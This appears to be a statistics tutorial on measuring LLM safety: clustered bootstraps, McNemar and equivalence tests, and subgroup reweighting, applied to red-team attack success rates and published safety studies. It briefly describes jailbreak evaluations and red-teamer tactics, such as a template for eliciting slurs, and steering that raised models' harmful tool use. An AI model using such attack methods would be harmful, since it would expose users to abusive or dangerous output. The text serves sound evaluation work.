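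When a model's answers to the same prompt vary, averaging several of them reduces the randomness that comes from the model's choice of words, but not the randomness that comes from the choice of prompts. Miller gives the example of a test with yes-or-no outcomes, where each question's probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

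Attacks by the same human red-teamer also form a cluster, because a skilled attacker succeeds repeatedly. The crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues made an average of 120 attacks each. If each worker made 120 attacks on one model, and the results within each worker had a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the ASR would grow by a factor of 1 + 119 × 0.05, or about 7, and the standard error by a factor of about 2.6. The bootstrap should therefore resample workers, keeping all of each worker's attacks on every model.

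Raters are harder to handle because each one usually labels responses to many prompts. If three people label every response, resampling the prompts with their labels attached gives an interval for how these three people would label responses to new prompts. To cover other raters as well, the bootstrap must also resample the raters. With only three raters, one resample in nine would consist of the same person three times, so the result would be crude. A statistical model that estimates the variation between raters directly works better.

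*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) builds such a model for tests in which language models act as judges. It adds the variation between judge models and between prompt wordings to the variation between test items. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites the gap as 40% to 60%, but Messing's paper now gives the higher range. At that range, a correct interval would be two to three times as wide as the usual one.

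More data can make this problem worse. Messing had three judge models score 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, under five wordings. The target was the average over all the judges and wordings. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 the nominal 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time. The intervals had narrowed around one judge's average verdict, which differed from the panel's average.

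Whether to use these wider intervals depends on the claim. An analyst who reports only a named judge's verdicts can leave other judges out, and Messing accepts that an interval for a fixed panel should resample only the comparisons. But readers seldom care about one judge's verdicts for their own sake.

### Practice in 2026

Some developers still redraw a model's attempts at each problem when they should redraw the problems. Messing points out that OpenAI's system cards do this, and that OpenAI itself warns that it can make the intervals too tight. The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on 89 tasks, also reflect only the variation between reruns. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16. New tasks could change the order, so the published intervals do not support the four separations. However,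 overlap is only weak evidence that two models are equal, as the intervals for A and B showed.

Several safety studies choose the unit they resample more carefully. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of language models and counted how often the models then proposed harmful actions with software tools. Each condition has 800 responses, from 40 scenarios in five languages with four samples per language. Related scenarios are grouped into only 19 families. The bootstrap resamples these families 10,000 times, keeping each family's languages, samples and conditions together. Bonás and colleagues note that the 10,000 draws make the calculation more stable but add no new scenarios.

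The effect of this choice varies even within the study. One alteration raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful actions from 54% to 73%, an increase of 19.7 points. The family bootstrap gives an interval of 7.5 to 34.5 points for this increase, nearly three times as wide as the interval of about 15 to 24 from the formula for independent responses. Another alteration lowered the same model's rate by 26.5 points in a different setting. The family bootstrap interval for that decrease is 20.4 to 31.6 points, only slightly wider than the formula's 22 to 31. Presumably the first alteration worked on some families and not on others, while the second had a more even effect. An analyst therefore can't correct the formula's interval by widening it by a fixed factor.

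Translation produces even larger families. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 requests from HarmBench into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages by translating templates and filling their blanks with different words. A bootstrap for such data should redraw the 200 source requests and keep each request's family of prompts together. One model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, had an ASR of 0% on the English originals and 13.7% on the translations. The standard error of the second figure would be about 0.1 points if the translated prompts were all independent, and 2.4 points if all the prompts in a family succeeded or failed together. The actual standard error is between these values, since Neuwinger and colleagues found that most unsafe answers came from templates that succeeded with some fillings and failed with others.

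Smaller tests follow the same principle. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question in two sets of 30 questions about a model's dispositions, and redrew whole questions so that the paraphrases of each stayed together. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of how well models defend against manipulation in live conversations, redraws whole families of scenarios from a set of 20. It uses the same draws for every model, which keeps the models' results paired.

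The boundaries between families are not always obvious, and Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that requests in different families can share a theme. *SameFact* handled this uncertainty by repeating its analysis with different units. It first resampled pairs of prompts, then the 43 families of templates behind them, and then 51 narrower groups. Its conclusion that the effects differ between experimental conditions held whether it resampled the families or the narrower groups. It also left out each family in turn to check whether any single one drove the main results.

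When a claim is about models in general, the number of models tested limits the precision. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. Each request appeared once in plain words and three times in fragments that the model had to piece together. At the shortest context length, every model handled all 100 plain requests safely, but the share handled safely was 44.4 percentage points lower on average for the fragmented versions.

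That average comes from 4,500 responses to fragmented requests, and treating them as independent would give a margin of about 1.5 points either way. For a claim about these 15 models, the program should redraw the 100 requests, keeping each one together with all the models' responses to it. For a claim about language models of this kind, it should redraw the models instead, which gives an interval of roughly 31 to 58 points. This interval is wide because the drop ranged from about 9 points for GPT-oss-120b to 92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it supports the broader claim only if the 15 models are a fair sample. *RideWay* also switches units, redrawing tasks to put intervals around its leaderboard scores and models to study how two measures correlate across models.

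### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval covers only the variation that the redraws reproduce. The most serious omission in safety tests is judge error, because the program copies each label along with its prompt without checking it. In *PRISM*, one alteration reduced harmful actions by Llama-3.1-70B by 35.2 points, with an interval of 23.2 to 46.5. When Bonás and colleagues had other language models judge that model's responses, the estimated reduction ranged from 12.4 points, far below the interval, to 38.6.

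The interval also leaves out variation between training runs. If a developer trained model B again from a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of training), the result would be a somewhat different model with a different ASR. This doesn't matter to a customer choosing between the released versions of A and B, but a researcher who claims that B's training method makes models safer would need to redraw from several training runs. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* does this by treating all the results from one seed as a block. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), a test of vision-language models, redraws 144 families of related questions and states that its intervals leave out variation between versions of a model, between random seeds for the answers, and between sources of data.

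A redraw also cannot contain a kind of prompt that was never on the list. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) warns that its intervals do not show how the results would change with other datasets or families of prompts, and *Beyond Detection* says that its intervals do not guarantee performance in deployment. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that contains no coded hate speech, whose estimates would be precise but incomplete. The 400 prompts for A and B include none about illegal drugs, so even a very narrow interval around their 6.0 points would not show which model handles such requests more safely.

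## What a significance test says and what an effect size adds

The interval for the difference between models A and B, from 1.9 to 10.1 percentage points, is built around the observed gap to account for chance. A significance test instead starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are equally safe.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs. With b for the prompts on which only A failed and c for those on which only B failed,

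statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (48 − 24)² / 72 = 8.0

If A and B are equally likely to be the one that fails, the gap b − c averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(b + c), which is 8.5 here. The observed gap of 24 is 2.83 standard deviations from zero, and 2.83 squared is 8.0. About 0.5% of a bell curve lies at least 2.83 standard deviations from its centre in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.005.

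*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses the test to compare refusals on prompts that contain a cue about testing with refusals on the same prompts containing a cue about deployment. The study runs the test separately for each model and language, so that correlated translations of the same prompt are not pooled in one test.

The bell curve is an approximation, and statisticians have proposed several alternatives. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares them and illustrates the differences with a medical study in which 16 patients had a complete response only after an extra treatment and 6 had one only before it.

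| Version | Method | p-value for 48 v 24 | p-value for 16 v 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | Bell curve | 0.0047 | 0.033 |
| Continuity-corrected | Bell curve, with the gap reduced by 1 | 0.0067 | 0.055 |
| Exact | Coin-toss probabilities | 0.0063 | 0.053 |
| Mid-p | Exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split | 0.0046 | 0.035 |

The choice of version makes no practical difference for A and B, but it determines whether the medical result is significant. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact version's false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it is too cautious. The asymptotic version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p version's rate always stayed below 5%. They recommend the mid-p version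 and advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions, which are the two that *evalci* uses.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models become less safe when they reason before answering. They sent about 1,600 harmful prompts to each of four sizes of Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off, and tested each model in both modes. With reasoning on, the share of harmful answers rose at all four sizes. The increase was clearly significant for the three smaller models. For the largest, it was 1.7 percentage points. The bootstrap interval of 0.06 to 3.44 points excludes zero, but the exact p-value of 0.0535 narrowly misses significance.

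The reported figures imply that 112 prompts drew a harmful answer only with reasoning on and 84 only with it off. For that split, the mid-p value is 0.046 and the exact test gives 0.0535. The apparent conflict therefore arises because the exact test is conservative, and the two values do not justify opposite conclusions.

### The paired permutation test

A permutation test uses shuffling instead of the bell curve. If the models behave alike on every prompt, it doesn't matter which response is labeled A and which is labeled B. The program therefore swaps the two labels with probability one half on each of the 400 prompts, then recomputes the difference in attack success rate (ASR). It repeats this for 10,000 rounds, and the p-value is the share of rounds with a difference of at least 6.0 points in either direction.

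Swapping turns a +1 into a −1 and leaves a zero unchanged, so only the 72 discordant pairs affect the p-value. For labels of 0 or 1, the permutation test is equivalent to McNemar's exact test. Trying every possible combination of swaps would give a p-value of 0.0063, so about 63 of 10,000 random rounds will be at least as extreme as the real result.

Shuffling also works for severity grades and for families of related prompts. Suppose again that the 400 prompts are 80 requests in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.4 within a request. McNemar's test would still give a p-value of 0.005, because it treats all 400 prompts as independent. A permutation test that swaps all five wordings of a request together would give roughly 0.08.

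The bootstrap resamples the prompts without changing each model's labels, which simulates variation around the observed difference. The permutation test shuffles the labels between the models on the same prompts to simulate the variation expected if the models did not differ.

### The same p-value for a gap one tenth the size

Suppose testers compare two other models on 40,000 prompts. The first model alone fails on 3,720 of them, and the second alone fails on 3,480. McNemar's statistic is (3,720 − 3,480)² / 7,200 = 8.0, the same as for A and B, so the p-value is again about 0.005. But the difference in ASR is only 0.6 percentage points (240/40,000).

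Rewriting the statistic shows why the two tests agree:

statistic = number of prompts × (difference in ASR)² / share of discordant prompts

For A and B this is 400 × 0.06² / 0.18, and for the larger test it is 40,000 × 0.006² / 0.18. The two values are equal because having a hundred times as many prompts exactly offsets a difference one tenth the size. Conversely, the 6-point difference in the first row of the table is not significant because it was measured on only 100 prompts.

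| Prompts | Discordant pairs | Difference (points) | Statistic | p-value | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 v 6 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.16 | −2.2 to 14.2 |
| 400 | 48 v 24 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.005 | 1.9 to 10.1 |
| 40,000 | 3,720 v 3,480 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.005 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

### Why a report needs both

An effect size and an interval help readers judge whether a difference is large enough to act on. An operator considering replacing model A with model B may have to accept higher costs or more refusals of harmless requests. On 10,000 requests as hard as those in the test, a difference of 6.0 points means 600 fewer harmful responses, while a difference of 0.6 points means 60. The operator might reasonably accept these drawbacks for the first reduction but not for the second. The size matters less to a researcher who only wants to know whether reasoning changes safety at all, but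 few people read a model comparison only to learn that.

A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of prompts, so it cannot show how large the difference is. Some published rankings still use significance alone. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which tests whether language models write malicious code in response to innocent-looking requests, draws an arrow from one model to another when the first is significantly safer by McNemar's test, regardless of how large the gap is.

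The position of a confidence interval shows how large the difference is, and its width shows how precisely the test measured it. The intervals of 1.9 to 10.1 points and 0.2 to 1.0 points have matching p-values, but the first indicates a much larger difference.

A 95% confidence interval consists of the values of the true difference that a significance test would not reject at the 5% level. Someone who knows that the difference is 6.0 points and the p-value is 0.005 can reconstruct the interval, because the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which makes one standard error about 2.1 points. Sceptics are therefore right that the interval contains no new evidence, and nobody should present it as independent confirmation of the test. But a reader who has only the p-value can't reconstruct the interval, since 0.005 fits both invented tests.

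The bootstrap is useful because several summaries, including the risk ratio, have no simple formula for their confidence intervals. A macro-average, which weights every harm category equally regardless of how many prompts it contains, needs a special formula, and the median severity of the harmful responses has no convenient one.

However, as Miller points out, the formula is enough for a plain difference between two rates. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to warn against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, and each harm category in the running example has only 50. The bootstrap also can't make up for a poorly chosen summary statistic. More than 80% of each model's responses are harmless, so the median grade over all responses would be zero for both A and B, and practically every redraw would show no difference.

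Another complaint is that readers look only at whether an interval includes zero, which turns it back into a test. Miller does this in an invented example where one model trails another by 3.1 points on a coding test, with an interval from −7.2 to 1.0, and describes the difference as indistinguishable from noise. That is true, but the interval is also consistent with a deficit of 7 points, which a buyer would want to know. It is better to compare the interval with the smallest difference that would change the decision. The intervals of 1.9 to 10.1 points and 0.2 to 1.0 points both exclude zero, but if the operator needs an improvement of at least 2 points to justify switching, the first is almost entirely favourable and the second is entirely unfavourable.

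The objection to dropping tests altogether is more serious, because people are good at inventing explanations and, without a test, may explain an estimate that is only noise. Latif and colleagues, for example, retrained a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with several methods meant to make it safer, including GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They then ran the same 200 harmful prompts twice with the same recorded settings. The GRPO model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. A reader who saw only one run could have explained why GRPO damages safety or why it helps, depending on the run. With eight responses to each prompt, the difference shrank to −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 1.6.

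Arawjo puts intervals and effect sizes first in the software package *evalstats* but keeps p-values, partly because journals and researchers expect them. A better reason to keep them is that they help protect against overinterpretation. With the eight harm categories of the running example, an analyst has eight chances to mistake noise for a real difference. A test sets a minimum standard for a difference to meet before the analyst tries to explain it, provided that the analyst corrects for the number of tests.

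### Why "not significant" does not mean "equally safe"

Of the 50 medical misinformation prompts, A alone failed on 2 and B alone failed on 7. The difference in ASR is −10 points, with a 95% interval from about −21 to 1. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.10 (asymptotic) or 0.18 (exact), so the difference is not significant.

It would be wrong to conclude that A and B are equally safe on medical questions. The interval includes zero, but it also includes the possibility that B fails 20 points more often. The test is simply too small. If B's true ASR in this category were 10 points higher than A's, a test with 50 prompts would still miss significance about 60% of the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference:

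number of prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired scores / difference²

With 18% of prompts discordant and a difference of 10 points, the variance is 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17, and the formula gives about 130 prompts.

### Equivalence tests

A claim that two models are equally safe needs a separate test, called an equivalence test. The analyst first chooses a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least this margin, rather than the usual hypothesis of no difference, and the data must reject it to support the claim.

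The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test must reject the possibility that A's ASR is at least 5 points higher than B's, and the other that it is at least 5 points lower. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) explains that if each test uses the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies inside the range from −5 to 5. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the 95% interval instead, which is stricter.

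For medical misinformation, the 90% interval runs from −19.6 to −0.4 points, which extends far beyond the 5-point margin. This interval excludes zero, but the wider 95% interval, which corresponds to the usual test, includes it. The data therefore establish neither a difference at the 5% level nor equivalence. With nine discordant pairs in 50 prompts, the 90% interval extends almost 10 points on each side of the estimate, so the data could not have established equivalence whatever the difference had been. Even if the models performed identically on medical misinformation, testers would need about 620 medical prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

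In the test with 40,000 prompts, the 90% interval is 0.25 to 0.95 points. The two models differ significantly but are also equivalent within a margin of 2 points. Gringras (2026) reports a real example in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. A scaffold is a program that wraps a language model and organises its work, for example by making it alternate between reasoning and acting. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, using a preregistered margin of 2 points. Averaged over models and benchmarks, a scaffold called ReAct lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. A scaffold called map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, which was outside the margin. Gringras also found that switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions lowered the score on a test of factual recall by 1.0 point. That change was not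 significant, but Gringras does not call the two formats equivalent, because the data did not establish equivalence.

An operator replacing A with B may care only whether B is worse by more than the margin, not whether it is much safer. A non-inferiority test checks this using only one of the two one-sided tests. B easily passes on the full list, since the whole interval for A minus B is above zero. On medical misinformation, it fails with any margin below about 20 points.

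A wide enough margin in an equivalence test makes any two models equivalent, so the analyst should have a reason for the margin and fix it before seeing the data. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points because its difficulty levels have the same tolerance. McNemar's test found differences between the languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so all four counted as equivalent. That margin may be sensible for puzzles, but it would count models A and B, with ASRs of 19.5% and 13.5%, as equally safe even though A fails 1.44 times as often. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that its 5-point margin equals the threshold it uses for one of the effects under study, so a result can be "equivalent" and still be compatible with an effect of that size. Its equivalence test also had to be based on three runs, because individual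 results had not been linked across conditions and could not be paired.

An equivalence test is weaker evidence when its margin is chosen after the results are known, since the analyst can choose one that the data will pass. *PRISM*, the study of altered internal activations, includes an equivalence test with a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested. All five comparisons fell inside the margin, but the researchers label the test exploratory because they had already seen the main results. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) derives the conditions under which a margin can depend on the data and still be valid.

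With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be significant, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin within which the data would support equivalence, instead of choosing one. That margin is about 1 point for the test with 40,000 prompts, 9.5 points for A and B on the full list, and almost 20 points for medical misinformation. Readers can decide whether a difference of that size matters.

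### A bootstrap tail probability is not a test of the null hypothesis

Analysts sometimes compute a p-value from a bootstrap they have already run. They count the redraws in which the difference is zero or has the opposite sign, divide by the total number of redraws, and double the result. For A and B, about 26 of 10,000 redraws have a difference of zero or less, which gives a p-value of about 0.005, close to the one from McNemar's test.

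The agreement is not guaranteed. The redraws vary around the observed difference of 6.0 points, whereas a significance test requires the variation around zero expected if the null hypothesis were true. The two patterns are similar when the differences spread evenly and by about the same amount in both. To turn the bootstrap into a real test, the program must first shift the paired scores so that their average is zero, then count how often a redraw is at least 6.0 points from zero. *evalci* offers this version alongside the permutation test.

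Using the bootstrap tail probability as a p-value can be badly misleading when counts are small. Suppose that only A fails on 5 of 50 prompts and B never fails alone. No resample can then favour B, and the difference is zero only if the resample misses all five prompts, which happens 0.5% of the time. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a tail probability of 0.01. Under the null hypothesis, however, each of the five prompts is equally likely to go against A or B. All five go the same way once in 16 times, so the exact McNemar p-value is 0.0625, and even the mid-p value is 0.03.

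Latif and colleagues report tail probabilities for their retrained versions of VibeThinker-3B and state that these are neither exact randomization tests nor bootstrap tests centred on the null hypothesis. They redrew the 200 prompts 5,000 times, keeping all eight responses per prompt together. The smallest value above zero is 0.0004, which is one redraw in 5,000, doubled. In a comparison of their own method, ESPG, with a simpler variant, one redraw fell on the wrong side of zero. They report this as "below 0.001" and would do the same if no redraw had, because a count of zero in 5,000 does not make the probability zero.

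Latif and colleagues' main result does not depend on the shortcut. ESPG lowered the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, a change of −5.5 points with an interval from −7.6 to −3.5. The factors that the redraws hold fixed are a greater concern. They trained one model with each method, had already checked earlier versions on the same 200 prompts, and used the same model to supply the training rewards and judge the final responses.

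For the GRPO model, the tail probability was 0.857. Latif and colleagues caution against reading the small overall difference as proof that nothing changed, since the estimates for the two sets of prompts had opposite signs. They did not fix a margin in advance, but a 2-point margin would have contained the overall interval of −1.9 to 1.6 points and not the intervals for the separate sets, which were −3.5 to 0.8 and −1.9 to 3.9.

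## Dividing red-team results into subgroups

Model A's attack success rate (ASR) is 6.0 percentage points higher than model B's over all 400 prompts, but 10 points lower on medical misinformation. A company that makes a health app would care more about the medical figure. Medical misinformation is an example of a subgroup, a set of test prompts that share a property such as a harm category or a language. The testers must choose that property before the models respond.

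### The usual divisions

| Division | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Harm category | For which harms is one model safer than the other? |
| Style of attack | Does the difference hold for role-play and disguised wording as well as plain requests? |
| Language | Does safety in English carry over to other languages? |
| Length of conversation | Does a model that declines a single request give way after several turns? |
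| People named in the prompt | Does a model produce abuse about some groups more readily than about others? |
| Red-teamer | Does the result depend on a few skilled or prolific attackers? |
| Rater | Would other people see the same difference in the same responses? |

Prompts in different subgroups usually differ in other ways too. If the fraud prompts are better written than the weapons prompts, a higher ASR on fraud does not show that models guard less well against fraud. Comparing models A and B within the fraud category avoids this problem, because both answer the same prompts.

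To study the effect of one property of a prompt, testers should change only that property. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote four prompts for each of 120 harmful aims, combining abstract or specific wording with the presence or absence of an explicit cue to the risk. Testers can also vary the language by translating each prompt, or the people mentioned by changing only the name of the group.

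Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm show why subgroups matter. Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 99.28% of single requests that posed a potential risk, but Anthropic rated its behaviour appropriate in only 69% of longer conversations. The longer conversations also contain different requests and have their own grading standard, so conversation length alone does not explain the 30-point gap.

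### Who attacked

In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. They averaged more than 600 attacks each, compared with fewer than 30 for the other workers. The overall success rate therefore mostly reflects the methods of about 50 people.

Some of those methods were repetitive. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers reused a template asking for an insulting term that began with a given letter and referred to a given group. Workers also differed in skill, so the researchers estimated how effective each worker was. Their main results did not change when they adjusted for these differences and for the most prolific workers.

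The researchers could not check whether attackers of different ages or backgrounds found different weaknesses. Although 115 workers filled in a demographic survey, the researchers had collected the data anonymously, so they could not link the answers to the attacks. Researchers who want to divide results by a characteristic of the red-teamers have to record it during the test.

The 12 models also received different numbers of attacks. One received 17,739, because the researchers needed its responses as training data, and another received 1,151. If all attacks were independent, an interval for the attack success rate against the second model would be about four times as wide as one for the first.

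### Who rated

Dividing results by rater keeps the prompts and responses the same and changes only the labels. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. They sought equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging it unsafe. A companion set contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States.

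Every rater judged all 350 conversations, so no group could appear stricter just because it was given worse conversations. Precision still depends on the number of people in each group. The 13 multiracial raters supplied 4,550 ratings, but a bootstrap that generalises to other multiracial raters must resample those 13 people.

Which group of raters agreed with one another most depends on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance agreement, but the share of raters who chose the most popular answer was highest among white raters.

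Expert labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The share of unsafe conversations is therefore 26 points higher under the expert labels. This gap is far larger than the 6-point difference between models A and B, but it would cancel out of that difference if it were the same for both models. We can't check this with DICES because its conversations were not collected to compare two models.

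Aroyo and colleagues also used earlier safety labels to choose the 350 conversations, taking about half from those labelled unsafe. This gives raters many conversations to disagree about, but the share of unsafe conversations is therefore not an estimate of the chatbot's ASR.

### Why the subgroup must come before the response

Selecting by response does more damage when the aim is to compare models. An analyst might set refusals aside and ask how often each model causes harm "among responses that engaged with the request". Suppose that models C and D answer the same 100 prompts:

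| Prompts | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ambiguous | Engages with all, 10 harmful | Engages with all, 10 harmful |
| 60 fairly clear | Declines all | Engages with all, 10 harmful |
| 20 blatant | Declines all | Declines all |
| **ASR, all prompts** | **10%** | **20%** |
| **Harmful share of engaged responses** | **50% (10 of 20)** | **25% (20 of 80)** |

Model D gives twice as many harmful responses as model C and is not safer on any kind of prompt. But the percentage of engaged responses that are harmful is half as high for D as for C, because the two percentages cover different sets of prompts. D's 80 engaged responses include 60 to fairly clear prompts that C declined.

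The analyst can keep engagement in the analysis by treating it as a result. Out of 100 prompts, C declines 80, answers 10 safely and answers 10 harmfully, while D declines 20, answers 60 safely and answers 20 harmfully. Because these counts share a denominator, a reader can weigh D's 50 extra safe answers against its 10 extra harmful ones.

Choosing prompts because one model failed on them causes a similar problem by making that model look worse. In the running example, A failed on 78 prompts and B failed on 30 of those, so a test made of the 78 prompts would give A an ASR of 100% and B an ASR of 38%. A test made of the 54 prompts on which B failed would give B 100% and A 56%.

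New models are often compared with their predecessors on prompts designed to defeat those predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) from attacking models that were told to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps to show whether Astra can resist attacks unlike those it trained on, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

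A filter based on behaviour can sometimes be justified. Wang and colleagues gave every prompt to 25 models twice, once with an instruction to describe the aim behind it and once as an ordinary request. Their main analysis keeps a pair of wordings, one abstract and one specific, only if the model understood the aim in both. In the 2,335 of 3,000 pairs that remained, specific wording lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 points. Without the filter the drop was 16.4 points, so the filter made little difference. A stricter standard of understanding left only 766 pairs and a drop of 6.4 points. The drop may be smaller because wording affects models less when they fully understand a request, or because the remaining pairs come from different models and easier prompts.

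The filter suits Wang and colleagues' question because each pair compares two wordings within the same model. It would not suit a ranking of the 25 models, because it keeps a different set of prompts for each model.

Some subgroups, such as those based on conversation length, also depend on the model's responses. An attacker who succeeds on the second turn may stop there, so a subgroup of two-turn conversations will contain many quick successes. Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns but did not enforce a strict limit. In data like theirs, it is safer to divide by the number of turns the testers planned, or to report the share of all attacks that had succeeded by each turn.

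Topic labels can have the same weakness. Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to read 1,000 finished transcripts and give each up to two of 20 topic tags. A reviewer who has seen a violent reply may be more likely to tag the attack as violent. The workers also wrote a short description of each attack before starting it, so categories based on those descriptions could not depend on the reply.

### How the mix of prompts can reverse a comparison

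Even with properly defined subgroups, an overall comparison can mislead if the models faced different mixes of prompts. Suppose that A and B had each received 1,000 prompts from separate teams of red-teamers, and that A's team preferred hard attacks:

| Prompts | A: harmful / total | A's ASR | B: harmful / total | B's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 240 / 800 | 30% | 70 / 200 | 35% |
| Easy | 10 / 200 | 5% | 64 / 800 | 8% |
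| **All** | **250 / 1,000** | **25%** | **134 / 1,000** | **13.4%** |

Model A has a lower ASR than Model B on both hard and easy prompts, but its overall ASR is nearly twice B's. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 80% of A's prompts were hard and only 20% of B's were, so the overall figures mainly compare A on hard prompts with B on easy ones.

In the running example, both models answered the same 400 prompts, so the overall difference of 6.0 points is an average of the eight category differences and must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. The overall difference can fall outside that range when people improvise their attacks, when an analyst compares models on traffic from different users, or when a reader compares one developer's published rate with another's.

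Randomly assigning attackers to models also balances the attackers each model faces, on average. Ganguli and colleagues assigned their workers at random, but some of their models were trained on earlier attacks against another model. Part of the data must therefore come from before those models existed, and randomisation cannot balance the attackers across the two periods.

### Reweighting the subgroups

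The remedy is to compare the models within each subgroup and then combine the differences with the same weights for both models:

reweighted difference = sum over subgroups of [ weight × (A's ASR − B's ASR) ]

The weights add up to 1. For the hard and easy prompts, the differences are −5 and −3 points. Equal weights give an overall difference of −4 points, and no other weights can make A look worse than B. When the differences in every subgroup have the same sign, the weights affect only the size of the overall difference.

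In the running example, medical misinformation points the other way from the other seven categories, so the weights matter more. The list has 50 prompts in each category, which gives every category a weight of 12.5%. Suppose that the company behind the health app expects 30% of the harmful requests it receives to concern medical misinformation and 10% to fall into each other category:

| Harm category | Difference, A − B (points) | Contribution at 12.5% each | Contribution for the health app |
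|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 12 | 1.50 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 10 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Weapons | 4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Privacy | 8 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| Cybercrime | 16 | 2.00 | 1.6 |
| Medical misinformation | −10 | −1.25 | −3.0 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | **6.0** | **2.8** |

The difference falls from 6.0 to 2.8 points. Its standard error combines the errors of the eight categories:

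standard error = √( sum over subgroups of [ weight² × (standard error in the subgroup)² ] )

This comes to 2.3 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.8 to 7.4. B does better on the test as a whole, but the results don't show which model is safer for the health app. More than half of the variance comes from the 50 medical prompts, so adding medical prompts would narrow the interval most efficiently. If the other categories share the remaining weight equally, the estimate favours A only when medical misinformation makes up more than about 45% of harmful requests.

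Weights can represent how often each kind of request occurs or how much harm it does. Analysts should state which they mean and fix the weights before seeing the results, since they could otherwise make either model score better in this example by changing the medical weight. Reweighting corrects only for differences in the mix of subgroups, so the comparison would still be biased if A's "hard" prompts were harder than B's.

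### What two developers publish

In its main table, Anthropic pools Opus 5's single-request results from all 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the overall harmless response rate has a margin of ±0.16 points. The table omits the number of prompts in each area and language, so readers cannot reweight the result. Anthropic reports separate single-request rates for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, each combining all seven languages.

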